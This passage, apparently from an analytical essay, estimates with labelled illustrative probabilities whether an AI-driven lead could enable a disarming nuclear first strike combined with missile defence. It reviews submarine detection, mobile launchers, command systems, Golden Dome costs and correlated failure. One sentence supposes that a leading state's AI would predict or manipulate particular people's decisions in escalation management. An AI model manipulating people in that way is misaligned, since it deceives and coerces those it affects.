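- locate and destroy its mobile launchers, which scatter when the country raises its alert level;
- destroy all its silos, which stay in known places but withstand almost anything short of a direct hit;
- intercept the missiles that survive;
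- overcome the nuclear taboo, the deep reluctance of leaders to use nuclear weapons at all.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has an 80% chance of meeting each of the six requirements and that they are independent. The chance of meeting all six is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%. For a 90% chance overall, the attacker would need about 98% on each. If we don't know how the requirements depend on one another, 80% on each means the chance of meeting all six could be anywhere from zero to 80%.

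Six is only a rough count, though. Interception makes up for failures elsewhere on the list. The taboo affects whether a leader would order the strike, so an analyst who has already allowed for political will should leave it out, which raises the illustrative total to 33%. The list omits bombers, one of the three forces in Pimpale's longer post on the subject. The number of tasks also varies with the target, since not every nuclear power has mobile launchers.

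Some of the six also depend on others. Destroying a silo achieves nothing if its missile has already launched, so the 80% for silos must be the chance of success given that the attacker has suppressed launch on warning.

### One condition for every target

To meet each requirement to destroy a force, an attacker must destroy every weapon in it. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. If the rival also has a hundred mobile launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all the launchers is 37%. The chance of destroying all the submarines and all the launchers is 22%.

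| Chance of destroying each target | All of 10 | All of 100 | All of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |

On average, half a submarine and one launcher would survive the attacks on the ten submarines and hundred launchers, which would look like a great success by any ordinary military standard. But Winter-Levy says in the 80,000 Hours interview that each submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so if even one escaped, the attacker would probably not achieve any meaningful victory.

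Independence is a poor assumption for submarines of the same design. A method that finds one will probably find its sister ships, and a decoy that hides one may hide the others. If a strike has a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, its chance of destroying all ten is between 50% and 95%, depending on how the outcomes are related. Shared causes would usually raise that chance, but they would also make it more likely that several submarines escape together when the strike fails.

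Attackers can create alternatives by aiming several weapons at one target. If two independent shots each have a 90% chance of destroying it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99%. Lieber and Press (2006) used this approach in *The End of MAD?* (MAD is mutual assured destruction), which modelled an American first strike on Russia. According to Pimpale, their model assigned 2,890 warheads to 799 targets, an average of about 3.6 each. Extra warheads help against silos, which can't move, but not against a submarine the attacker hasn't found.

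### Submarines

Winter-Levy tells 80,000 Hours that missile submarines are hard to find because they patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar and carries sound in complicated ways, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might help find them by combining faint traces from sonar, magnetic detectors, satellites and underwater drones. But most of those drones can't operate for long, and full coverage would mean putting sensors in waters where a rival could sabotage them.

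History gives some reason to doubt experts who are confident that submarines are safe. Long and Green describe how the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines for much of the Cold War. Early Soviet missiles had a short range, so the submarines carrying them had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to come within reach of America. A network of American microphones on the seabed could detect them from hundreds of miles away, which let the United States send its own submarines to follow them, sometimes for an entire patrol. In 1970 alone, at least three of these American submarines hit the ones they were following. Yet civilian analysts kept writing that such tracking was close to impossible.

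Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said the navy could identify Soviet submarines individually and know where each was. He felt "very comfortable" that it could do something serious to them at short notice. This is a commander's account of a capability the navy never had to use. Long and Green say that many in the navy were confident of targeting a substantial portion of the Soviet submarines, not all of them. They take no position on whether an American first strike would ever have worked. Winter-Levy, who cites their work, thinks the tracking was better than people commonly acknowledge but never good enough for a disarming strike.

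The Soviet Union also adapted. In the 1970s it launched submarines with missiles of much longer range, so they could threaten the United States from waters near the Soviet coast, where the Soviet navy could protect them.

Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond. He argues that any algorithm is fundamentally limited in what it can extract from noisy and deliberately deceptive data. He also expects the main powers' sensors to improve in parallel, and thinks this will protect submarines more than it threatens them, because a navy can install and maintain sensors more easily near its own coast than across a distant ocean. Meanwhile, the number of US nuclear attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific, the main threat to Russian and Chinese submarines, fell from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022.

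Pimpale considers satellites more promising. Radar might detect the wake of a moving submarine in certain conditions, and lasers might detect even a stationary one in clear weather. He accepts that both would reveal positions only temporarily and that only underwater drones could track a submarine consistently. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) reviewed space-based sensors, quantum sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, improves detection, and he judged that improvement incremental. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

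Experts do not all agree that nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) can stay hidden. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), which looks ahead to the 2050s, is subtitled *The Coming SSBN Counter-Detection Task May Be Insuperable*. Counter-detection means keeping the submarines hidden.

These forecasts are in calendar years, so they could mislead if AI speeds up research. In a thought experiment in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. Stefanick's 20 years of progress would then take two. His expectation that rivals improve in parallel would also fail if only one of them had the AI. His argument about signals buried in noise would be less affected, since faster research doesn't restore information that the ocean has destroyed. Pruet and colleagues stress that nobody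 can yet reliably project how much AI will accelerate science.

### Mobile launchers

Lalwani tells 80,000 Hours that launchers can hide under netting, under bridges and in tunnels, and move in short bursts at night or beneath cloud. An attacker has to find them deep inside enemy territory and destroy them all at roughly the same time. Winter-Levy still thinks AI is well suited to the search. The United States probably collects more images and signals than its analysts can process, and software could greatly reduce the area they need to search.

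Several older studies also suggest that mobility does not guarantee survival. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes a growing ability, in the United States and elsewhere, to attack mobile nuclear forces. Long and Green cite reports that American intelligence located Soviet missiles carried on trains by intercepting their radio signals, though much of the record remains secret.

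In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without one confirmed kill. Long and Green have good reasons to consider this a poor guide to a nuclear strike. American intelligence had done almost nothing to learn where the Scuds operated, and a strike with fast nuclear missiles requires less exact knowledge of a target's position than one by aircraft with conventional bombs. Even so, according to a declassified history, the American government's standard against Soviet mobile missiles was to be able to destroy at least 50–75% of them, which could leave a quarter or more intact.

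In a doctoral thesis at MIT, MacDonald (2021) simulated constellations of radar satellites tracking mobile missile launchers and modelled attacks on both a peer and a weaker adversary. Tracking the launchers took 50 or more satellites, costing a few hundred billion dollars, and cheap countermeasures could defeat the system. In a later talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), he argued that other scholars had tacitly assumed countries would operate their launchers badly. He said that with simple changes to how they operate, launchers can easily survive today.

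The dispute goes back to at least 2007. Li's *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, published that year, cast doubt on whether a proposed American radar system could follow Chinese launchers persistently, given relatively simple countermeasures. But Li did not consider the launchers' survival guaranteed, because of the size of the American arsenal.

AI could reduce the cost of the satellites that MacDonald describes and speed up the analysis of their images. If it cut a price of a few hundred billion dollars tenfold, a superpower could easily afford the system. Countermeasures are a harder problem because they are already cheap. Winter-Levy points out that a country doesn't need advanced AI to cover its roads with netting, build decoys or drive its launchers faster. Pimpale agrees that defenders could build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly, but expects an attacker with better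 AI to find ways around countermeasures faster than the defender can produce new ones. That might work against decoys, which have to fool a sensor, but it is less clear how better AI would help against a tunnel.

### Command and control

An attack on a rival's command system can aim to delay retaliation or to prevent it. Delay is much easier, because the attacker only has to break or badly slow one step in the process of launching on warning. Pimpale lists six steps that happen in sequence: sensors detect the attack, the warning reaches leaders, they assess it, the order goes out, crews launch, and the missiles get clear. All six must happen in the half hour or so that a land-based missile takes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. As an invented example, an attacker with an independent 10% chance of disrupting each step would have a 47% chance of disrupting at least one.

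Pimpale calls this the most mature of the tasks and the one that depends least on AI. He also suspects that governments would wait for at least one detonation before retaliating fully, whatever their official policy, because warnings can be false. One night in 1980, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told that hundreds of missiles were on their way. He was a minute from telephoning the president when he learned in a second call that it was a false alarm.

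To prevent all retaliation, an attacker must also shut down the backups, so it again has to succeed at several things at once. Lalwani tells 80,000 Hours that the American system has more than 150 components, including satellites, radars, and fixed and mobile command centres. Some states have bunkers 700 metres underground, and AI is of little use against these because the difficulty is destroying them, not finding them. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to matter, and also the hardest to assess. An attacker would probably need continuous access to the rival's networks, which the rival might notice. The attacker also couldn't test its malware on the real target without appearing to start a war.

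Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, note that nuclear weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly. They see the transmission of launch orders as a possible weak point, along with the American president's sole authority to launch. Long and Green cite a source who claimed that American intelligence once found such a weakness in Soviet communications, which would have let it block orders to the missile forces, submarines and air forces. If that is right, one attack could have cut off all three forces from their orders at once, at least for a time. The Soviet Union apparently fixed the flaw later.

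Cutting communications would not cancel Britain's letters of last resort, because the submarines already carry them. The Soviet Perimeter system may have been less automatic than its reputation suggests. On Pimpale's reading of the evidence, if the leadership could not be reached, it passed launch authority to people in a bunker, who then decided whether to launch. A retired Soviet officer said planners had briefly considered full automation but rejected it because of the risk of accidental war. An attacker would still have to disable the bunker as well.

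Goldstein and Salib expect threatened states to go further, by giving more people authority to launch or by building fully automatic systems. Every such arrangement gives the defender another way to retaliate, and the attacker must block all of them at once. It also raises the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

### A surprise attack in peacetime

An attacker could shorten the list of requirements by striking by surprise. Pimpale explains that in peacetime, bombers sit on their airfields, Russian and Chinese mobile launchers stay in their garrisons, and most missile submarines are in port. Only a handful of submarines at sea have unknown positions. He concludes that two hard tasks remain: locating those submarines, and striking everything else before the rival can respond. If we assume for illustration that the tasks are independent and each has an 80% chance of success, the chance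 of completing both is 64%, compared with 26% for six requirements at the same odds. Surprise also reduces the number of targets. With three submarines at sea and a 95% chance of destroying each, the attacker has an 86% chance of destroying them all.

This is the best argument that a disarming strike needs fewer separate things to go right than it seems to, and it has some historical support. Andrew Marshall, an analyst at RAND, wrote in 1960 that Soviet bombers needed six to eight hours just to load and were "just sitting ducks", while many of his colleagues assumed that the United States couldn't find the bombers' bases. Lieber and Press also assumed that Russian forces would be on low alert when they concluded in 2006 that the United States was on the verge of nuclear primacy, meaning that it could conceivably disarm both Russia and China with a first strike.

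*Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), a post on a blog about Russia's nuclear arsenal, stressed how strong the claim of nuclear primacy was, since it meant destroying "literally every single one" of Russia's strategic launchers. Pimpale finds much of the analysis behind the claim persuasive but says it makes several optimistic assumptions. The analysis also describes a Russia still recovering from the Soviet collapse, with far weaker defences than it has today.

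In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press made a broader argument that doesn't depend on Russia's condition in 2006. They argued that technology is making it harder for states to hide and protect their arsenals. More accurate weapons make silos less protective, and better remote sensing makes concealment harder. Their case is strongest for fixed targets. Snyder and Pelopidas, in *New Era or New Error?* (2019), objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for applying the argument to American missile submarines.

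Surprise also requires the attacker to keep its preparations secret. Pimpale estimates that the preparations would take two to five years once the attacker had a large enough lead in AI. A rival that became suspicious could send its launchers out of their garrisons and more submarines to sea, which would restore the longer list of tasks. The taboo would probably be strongest against attacking a country at peace. In addition to the two hard tasks, Pimpale relies on missile defence, which he says is what makes the whole scheme viable. If secrecy, missile defence and the political will to attack are also given an invented 80% chance each, the overall chance falls from 64% to 33%.

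### What AI makes easier

Pimpale argues that the six requirements have protected deterrence because meeting them is too expensive, not because it is physically impossible. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without being superintelligent. As evidence, he cites the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28–48% of their money on research and development and another 21–22% on administration and sales, and most of that pays for mental work that AI might do.

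Those figures alone fall short of a tenfold saving. The remaining 31–51% goes on building and launching the rockets, so total spending would fall only two- or threefold even if AI eliminated all the other costs. Pimpale answers that production includes office work too, and that suppliers' prices would also drop. Some satellite components cost over $100,000, although their physical parts may cost only a few thousand. A tenfold cut therefore depends on savings throughout the supply chain. In his longer post, he accepts that even an infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments.

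AI would help most with requirements where money is the main obstacle, such as launching enough satellites or building enough interceptors. It would help less against silos, because attackers already know where they are and already have accurate weapons. Analysts disagree about whether money is the obstacle to finding submarines. Pimpale thinks enough satellites and drones could expose them, but Stefanick and Sanchez doubt that the sensors can detect them.

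Pimpale also expects AI to weaken the taboo, since more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. He estimates that a strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which he considers within the range of wars nations are willing to start. But Winter-Levy notes that when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its leaders also held back because they didn't want to start another war or look like the aggressor. Pimpale's estimate also assumes that the strike succeeds and nobody retaliates.

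Progress on most of the requirements can't make up for failure on one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI raised the chance of meeting five of the six requirements to 95% each, but the chance of destroying all the submarines stayed at 20%. If the requirements are independent, the strike would have a 15% chance of success, and perfecting the other five would raise that only to 20%. With the other five still at 95%, raising the chance of destroying all the submarines to 80% would bring the strike's chance of success to 62%.

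## How partial successes combine

Multiplying six probabilities assumes that an attacker either meets or fails each requirement. A real attacker might destroy most of a rival's launchers, or intercept most of the missiles that survived, and such partial successes can combine. The argument for decisive advantage can therefore have a third structure, in which the winner needs more than one route but not complete success on every route.

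The simplest version counts how many routes succeed. Engineers who draw fault trees call this a voting gate, which passes if at least a set number of the events beneath it happen. If five independent routes each have an illustrative 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 67%, at least two 26%, at least three 6%, and all five 0.03%.

Efforts to prevent nuclear retaliation can succeed partly, so counting how many succeed is too crude. A strike reduces the number of weapons that can retaliate, and defences reduce the number that arrive. Together they are decisive if the weapons that still get through would do no more damage than the attacker would accept.

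### How much retaliation is too much

Strategists call damage above that threshold unacceptable. The best-known attempt to quantify it came from Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, who wanted a rule for how many weapons were enough. His rule, "assured destruction", required American forces to be able to absorb a surprise attack and still do unacceptable damage to the Soviet Union. In 1965 he defined that damage as killing a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and destroying about two-thirds of Soviet industry. By 1968 he had lowered the figures to between a fifth and a quarter of the population and half of industry.

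Diminishing returns shaped these figures at least as much as any theory of what Soviet leaders could bear. The Pentagon estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30% of the Soviet population and destroy 76% of its industry. Another 400 would raise the totals only to 39% and 77%. McNamara wanted a level of damage that would certainly deter, so an attacker can't infer from them that anything less would be tolerable. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that leaders would recognise a decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb down on one of their own cities as a catastrophic blunder.

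Pimpale allows for a slightly higher threshold. He says an attacker's definition of success depends heavily on whether it would tolerate losing "a city or two", and that authoritarian governments and countries already at war might accept greater losses.

Winter-Levy tells 80,000 Hours that nuclear experts disagree about whether such differences matter. Most academics in the field think they don't, because even 10% of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Winter-Levy thinks the dispute is political rather than technological, and doubts that anyone could define unacceptable damage in advance.

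AI might also lower the threshold for a decisive advantage. In the discussion beneath *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the essay's writer notes that a government that cares about its citizens needs a far larger lead before it will attack than one that cares mainly about the long-term outcome. Once machines run the economy, leaders who are personally safe would have less practical need to protect civilians, and might take more risks with them. A country could then have a decisive advantage with weapons that would not have given it one before.

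### A strike and a shield against 600 warheads

Suppose a rival has 600 warheads, which is about the number the same essay gives for China. A strike destroys 90% of them, leaving 60. The attacker's defences then stop 90% of those 60, so six arrive on average:

600 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 6

If the rival launches all 60 surviving warheads and the defences have an independent 90% chance of stopping each one, the chance that none arrives is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. If the defences stop 99%, the average number that arrive falls from 6 to 0.6, and the chance that none arrives rises to about 55%. These percentages are invented, like those in the table.

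| Strike destroys | Warheads left | Defences stop | Average number arriving | Chance that none arrives | Chance that at most two arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 99% | 6 | 0.2% | 6% |
| 90% | 60 | 90% | 6 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 90% | 60 | 99% | 0.6 | 55% | 98% |
| 99% | 6 | 90% | 0.6 | 53% | 98% |
| 99% | 6 | 99% | 0.06 | 94% | over 99.9% |

Each layer reduces what the others have to achieve. An attacker relying on a strike alone would need a 99.998% chance of destroying each warhead to have a 99% chance that none arrives. With an equally effective strike and defence, each would need a 99.6% chance of stopping any warhead it faced. A third equally effective layer would lower this to 97.4%.

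All the layers still have to work very well. If one of the two 99.6% layers stopped only half of what reached it, the chance that nothing gets through would fall from 99% to about 30%. A decoy that fooled every interceptor in the same way could lower that chance further.

An attacker's chance of success depends as much on how much retaliation it would accept as on its technology. If its strike is 90% effective and its defence is 99% effective, it has little better than an even chance of avoiding all retaliation, but a 98% chance of losing no more than two cities, assuming that each warhead that gets through destroys one city.

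### Substitutes within a list of requirements

Pimpale's six requirements allow some substitution, because missile defence can make up for failures elsewhere on the list. He considers it essential because even a well-executed strike would probably miss something, such as a submarine or a few missiles launched before the attack reaches their silos. The stronger the defence, the less thorough the strike has to be, and vice versa.

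His list is less demanding if success on one requirement can make up for failure on another. With an illustrative 80% chance of meeting each of the six requirements, the chance of meeting them all was 26%. Suppose instead that a working defence can make up for a failure against any one of three forces (submarines, mobile launchers and silos), but not two. The attacker has a 51% chance of destroying all three forces and a 38% chance of failing against exactly one. The defence works in 80% of those cases, so the attacker avoids retaliation 82% of the time. The attacker must also suppress launch on warning and overcome the nuclear taboo, which makes the overall chance of success 52%, twice the earlier figure.

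How well a defence can make up for an incomplete strike depends on what the strike misses. A single submarine may carry 200 warheads, which could be too many for a defence designed to stop the few that survive a strike. If the defence could make up for missed launchers or silos but not for missed submarines, the total would be 46%.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* rests much of its case on combining a disarming strike with a missile shield. It argues that a disarming strike alone is unlikely to succeed and that a comprehensive shield would be impossibly expensive, but that the two together could plausibly succeed.

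Winter-Levy suggests that a cyberattack might buy time. Delaying the order to retaliate wouldn't destroy any weapons, but it could let the attacker strike again. If a first round destroyed 90% of the 600 warheads and a second destroyed 90% of the remainder, six would be left instead of 60. The delay would help only if the attacker could find the surviving weapons in that time. The cyberattack is therefore not a separate route in this case, because it helps by making the strike more complete.

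### Missile defence in 2026

These combinations rely on defences that stop 90% or 99% of what survives, and existing defences fall far short. Pimpale says the United States has 44 interceptors with 55% accuracy. If each shot is independent, a 99% chance of stopping one warhead takes six interceptors. The whole stock would be enough for about seven warheads, and stopping 60 would take 360 interceptors.

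Decoys sharply raise the number of interceptors needed. In space, a light decoy can resemble a warhead to radar and heat sensors, and according to Lalwani and Winter-Levy's interview with 80,000 Hours, decoys are often much cheaper than interceptors. If every warhead travelled with, say, ten decoys that sensors couldn't rule out, the defence would face 660 objects instead of 60 and need 3,960 interceptors. Winter-Levy thinks machine learning might help tell decoys from warheads, but it would need reliable data on the decoys, which rivals could hide, or corrupt with misleading missile tests.

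One way to avoid the problem of decoys is to hit a missile in its boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, before it has released any warheads or decoys. The rocket is then a single, bright and fairly slow target. But the interceptors have to be close to the launch site when the missile takes off, which for a site deep inside Russia or China means putting them in orbit.

The United States is trying to develop such interceptors as part of Golden Dome, the missile defence programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025. The order called for protection against attacks by major powers as well as smaller states. In September 2026, General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, described more modest first aims, according to *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (Xiaodon Liang, Arms Control Association, 2026). The Pentagon plans to connect existing systems by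 2028 to defend against attacks by rogue states and surprise attacks on American leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would rely on technology still in development.

Contractors have tested components of the space-based interceptors on the ground, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. Guetlein told lawmakers he doesn't yet know whether the military can build the interceptors affordably at scale, and that "if we cannot do it affordably, we will not go into production", according to MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years*.

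The most detailed independent estimate comes from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses spending for Congress. In May 2026 it estimated that a system broadly fulfilling Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Of that, $743 billion would go on some 7,800 armed satellites, which could engage only ten long-range missiles at once. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes CBO's explanation. The boost phase allows only three to five minutes for an interception, so the satellites must fly just 300 to 500 kilometres up, where they can't stay above one place. Keeping 20 within reach, enough for two shots at each of ten missiles, therefore takes thousands in orbit. Atmospheric drag also brings each satellite down after about five years, so keeping 7,800 in place for 20 years takes roughly 30,000.

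CBO concludes that Russia or China could overwhelm this system with the forces they already have. It stresses that the system is notional, because the Pentagon has not released its design. Guetlein puts the cost of the real programme at $185 billion over ten years and says outside estimates assume a larger system. Tom Karako, a missile defence expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that CBO had to assume the number and type of interceptors the system would need. The gap between the two totals is therefore weak evidence about whether a full shield is affordable, since Guetlein may be pricing a much smaller one.

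A satellite shield that can engage only ten missiles at once could still be dangerous in combination with a first strike. Suppose each of the 600 warheads in the earlier example is on its own missile. A strike that destroyed 99% of them would leave six, which the satellites could in principle engage. A strike that destroyed 90% would leave 60, and at least 50 would get past the satellites if the rival launched them together. Lalwani makes the same point about existing defences, which would probably work against a lone missile but much less well against a barrage. A defence that stops 99% of a small salvo may stop a much smaller share of a large one, so whether it can make up for an incomplete strike depends on how many missiles survive.

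### The price of an interceptor and the price of a warhead

Defence planners use the cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends on weapons. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so a rival can always afford to add missiles faster than the defence can add interceptors. He expects AI to reverse this. If the leader's interceptors came to cost $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defence would have the advantage.

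CBO's satellites are much further from breaking even. At $22 million each, the first 7,800 would cost about $172 billion, or $17 billion for each of the ten missiles they could engage. Even if the rival's missiles cost $100 million each, the defence would spend about 170 times as much. Cutting the defence's costs tenfold would still leave the ratio at 17 to 1. Cheaper rockets would make little difference, since CBO already assumes low launch prices and launches make up less than 5% of the cost of the space layer. Most of the savings would have to come from the satellites, where Pimpale expects AI to help most.

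A first strike changes this comparison in the attacker's favour. If the strike destroys 90% of whatever the rival builds, the rival has to buy ten missiles to add one to its retaliation. In Pimpale's example, a $10 million interceptor would then offset $10 million of spending on missiles, a one-to-one ratio without any cost reductions from AI. The attacker would also have to pay for the strike, and the rival would put its new missiles wherever they were most likely to survive. Surviving missiles could also carry cheap decoys, which complicates the calculation. Still, a strong enough first strike can make affordable a missile defence that looks unaffordable by itself.

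Pimpale imagines about 100,000 space-based interceptors, which he thinks AI would bring within a superpower's normal defence budget. At CBO's price they would cost $2.2 trillion. A tenfold price cut would reduce that to $220 billion, or $44 billion a year if each satellite lasts five years. The Pentagon's regular request for missile defence in 2026 was $43 billion, so his budget claim is reasonable if the tenfold cut happens.

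It is less clear whether 100,000 interceptors would be enough. At CBO's ratio of 780 satellites for every missile, they could engage about 128 missiles at once. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives a less favourable ratio. To be confident of stopping one Hwasong-18, a North Korean missile, a defence would need over 1,600 interceptors, and it would need far more against modern missiles that boost faster. Even at 1,600 per missile, 100,000 interceptors could handle only about 60. AI might design faster interceptors, which would reduce the number needed, but a rival could respond by building missiles that finish their boost sooner.

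A large constellation would also take years to build, and rivals could see it being built. The same essay points out that even the Trump administration's estimate of three years would give a rival time to add warheads or sabotage the unfinished project. If the rival in the main example doubled its arsenal to 1,200 warheads, an average of 1.2 would get through a 90% strike and a 99% defence, and the chance that none arrived would fall from 55% to 30%. Pimpale thinks a rival without comparable AI would lose a long contest of this kind because each new silo could cost it more than the attacker would spend to defeat it.

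Guetlein sees the same problem with today's prices. He told senators that firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at cheaper weapons can't work in the long run, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*. Winter-Levy tells 80,000 Hours that most experts still think the contest between missiles and defences strongly favours the side launching the missiles, which can fire from unexpected directions, use manoeuvring hypersonic weapons or attack the defences directly. Their judgement is based on known technology and roughly comparable rivals, but the race argument assumes that neither condition will last.

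### Weapons that don't arrive by missile

A perfect shield against ballistic missiles would still leave other ways to deliver nuclear weapons, such as bombers and low-flying cruise missiles. CBO's *National Cruise Missile Defense* describes America's ballistic missile defences as ill-suited to stopping cruise missiles because they are built to hit warheads high above the atmosphere. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that it says can travel thousands of miles. Winter-Levy suggests that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into a rival's territory in advance, and compares this with Ukraine's use of smuggled weapons to attack Russian airfields.

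Each of these is a way around a layer in the calculation. If the rival has one such weapon with a 30% chance of reaching its target (an invented figure), the 55% chance that no missile warhead arrives becomes a 38% chance that nothing arrives. Even a perfect missile shield would raise that chance only to 70%.

The attacker can add layers against these weapons too, such as patrols at ports, air defences or a strike on the bombers' bases. Weapons in place before a war also carry risks for their owner, since the rival might discover them or an accident might set one off. But slow weapons can still deter. A torpedo that takes days to arrive can destroy a coastal city, so leaders deciding whether to strike first have to take it into account.

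### Many small demands

Advantages can also build up without any attack on the rival's weapons. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes escalation management, in which the leading state makes one small demand after another. Each concession can make it harder for the rival to refuse the next demand. The threshold here is the point at which the rival would fight a nuclear war rather than concede.

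The gains from the demands add up, but so do the risks. If each of 20 demands had an illustrative 2% chance of triggering nuclear escalation, and the chances were independent, the chance that at least one did so would be 33%. Making 40 demands half as large, with a 1% risk each, would leave the total at 33%. Smaller demands make the strategy safer only if the risk of each demand falls faster than its size, for example because no leader would consider nuclear war over a demand below a certain size.

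The strategy could therefore fail if, as the objection holds, nobody can tell where that level is. According to the essay, the leading state's AI would have to predict or manipulate particular people's decisions to overcome this problem. Past concessions would be an unreliable guide for the AI, since later demands would come closer to the matters on which nuclear states resist most.

Military progress could make a state's demands on a rival more effective. Supporters of damage limitation argue that American threats to escalate become more credible if a rival believes the United States could greatly reduce the harm from retaliation. A state could therefore benefit from a strike force and a shield that it would never dare to use. Pimpale accepts, however, that revealing them would give the rival time to develop countermeasures.

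The rival's advantages can also compound. If China keeps improving its retaliatory forces, as *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts, the United States will stay unsure whether an attack could succeed, and that uncertainty will give China more time to improve them. Delay would help Russia much less, unless another country supplied it with computing power and advanced models.

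## Why several routes could fail together

Finding submarines, tracking mobile launchers and intercepting missiles from orbit would all take large numbers of cheap satellites. If satellites stay expensive, an attacker could lose all three routes at once. This is correlated failure, in which several routes tend to fail together because their failures share a cause. Correlated failure lowers the chance of decisive advantage if any one route is enough, and raises it if the attacker needs them all.

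### One uncertainty behind five routes

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 40% chance that the world favours the attacker, perhaps because AI makes military hardware very cheap. In that case each of five routes has a 50% chance of working, independently of the others. Otherwise none of them works. Each route then has a 20% chance overall, but the combined chances differ from those of five independent routes with 20% each:

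P(at least one) = 0.4 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 39%

P(all five) = 0.4 × 0.5⁵ = 1.25%

If the routes were independent, there would be a 67% chance that at least one works and a 0.03% chance that all do. Here, each route still works in 20 of 100 equally likely futures, but all the successes fall within the same 40 futures, so they overlap more. This lowers the chance that at least one route works and raises the chance that all of them do.

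The effect grows as the common cause becomes more important. In every row below, each route has a 20% chance overall:

| Chance that the world favours the attacker | Chance of each route in that world | At least one of five works | All five work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (independent routes) | 20% | 67% | 0.03% |
| 60% | 33% | 52% | 0.25% |
| 40% | 50% | 39% | 1.25% |
| 25% | 80% | 25% | 8% |
| 20% | 100% | 20% | 20% |

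Adding routes doesn't help much if they all depend on the same condition. Ten independent routes with a 20% chance each would give an 89% chance that at least one works. But if all ten can work only in a favourable world, and the chance of that is 40%, the chance that at least one works can't exceed 40%.

Evidence against one route is also evidence against the others. Suppose somebody shows that four of the five routes don't work. If the routes were independent, the fifth would still have a 20% chance. With the 40% common cause, the fifth route's chance drops to 2%, because four failures make it very likely that the world doesn't favour the attacker. An advocate who gives up four routes and falls back on the fifth, or on some unknown technology, can keep the original estimate for that fallback only if the four failed for reasons unrelated to it.

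Correlation can raise the total probability for an argument that combines "and" and "or" branches. In the earlier fault tree, with three conditions on one route and two on the other, independence gave a total of 4.8%. If the five conditions share the 40% common cause instead, the total is about 14%. Correlation makes the conditions within each route more likely to hold together, which raises the total more than the overlap between the routes lowers it.

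### Common-cause failure

Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure, and it worries them most in safety systems that rely on backups. The Fukushima nuclear power plant had 13 emergency diesel generators that could stand in for one another if one broke down, but in 2011 flooding from a single tsunami knocked out all but one of them.

A standard way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model. Each component has a probability Q of failing. A fraction β (beta) of that probability comes from causes that disable every component together, and the rest comes from independent faults. For n components that seldom fail:

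P(all fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

If three backups each have a 10% chance of failing and are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. If a tenth of each backup's failures come from a cause that disables all of them, the chance is about 1.1%. Adding more backups would barely reduce that chance, since the common cause alone contributes 1%.

For an attacker, alternative routes are backups for one another. In the example with the 40% chance of a favourable world, each route has an 80% chance of failing. The common cause accounts for 60 of those 80 percentage points, so beta is 75%. (Failures this frequent make the approximation inaccurate, so the exact calculation has to treat the two worlds separately.)

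Engineers estimate beta from records of past breakdowns, or from checklists of what the components share, such as their design, location or maintenance crew. Nobody has records of past attempts at decisive advantage through AI, so only the checklist method is available. The model also assumes that a common cause disables every component, but many of the causes in this debate would block only some routes.

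### Shared bottlenecks in research and production

The cost of hardware is the most common dependency among the routes that involve machines. The counterforce strike that Pimpale describes relies on cheaper surveillance satellites, interceptors and guidance. If AI doesn't make military research and production much cheaper, the attacker loses its ability to find submarines and launchers, along with its missile shield. Aschenbrenner's swarms of tiny drones would probably fail too, because they have to be manufactured by the million.

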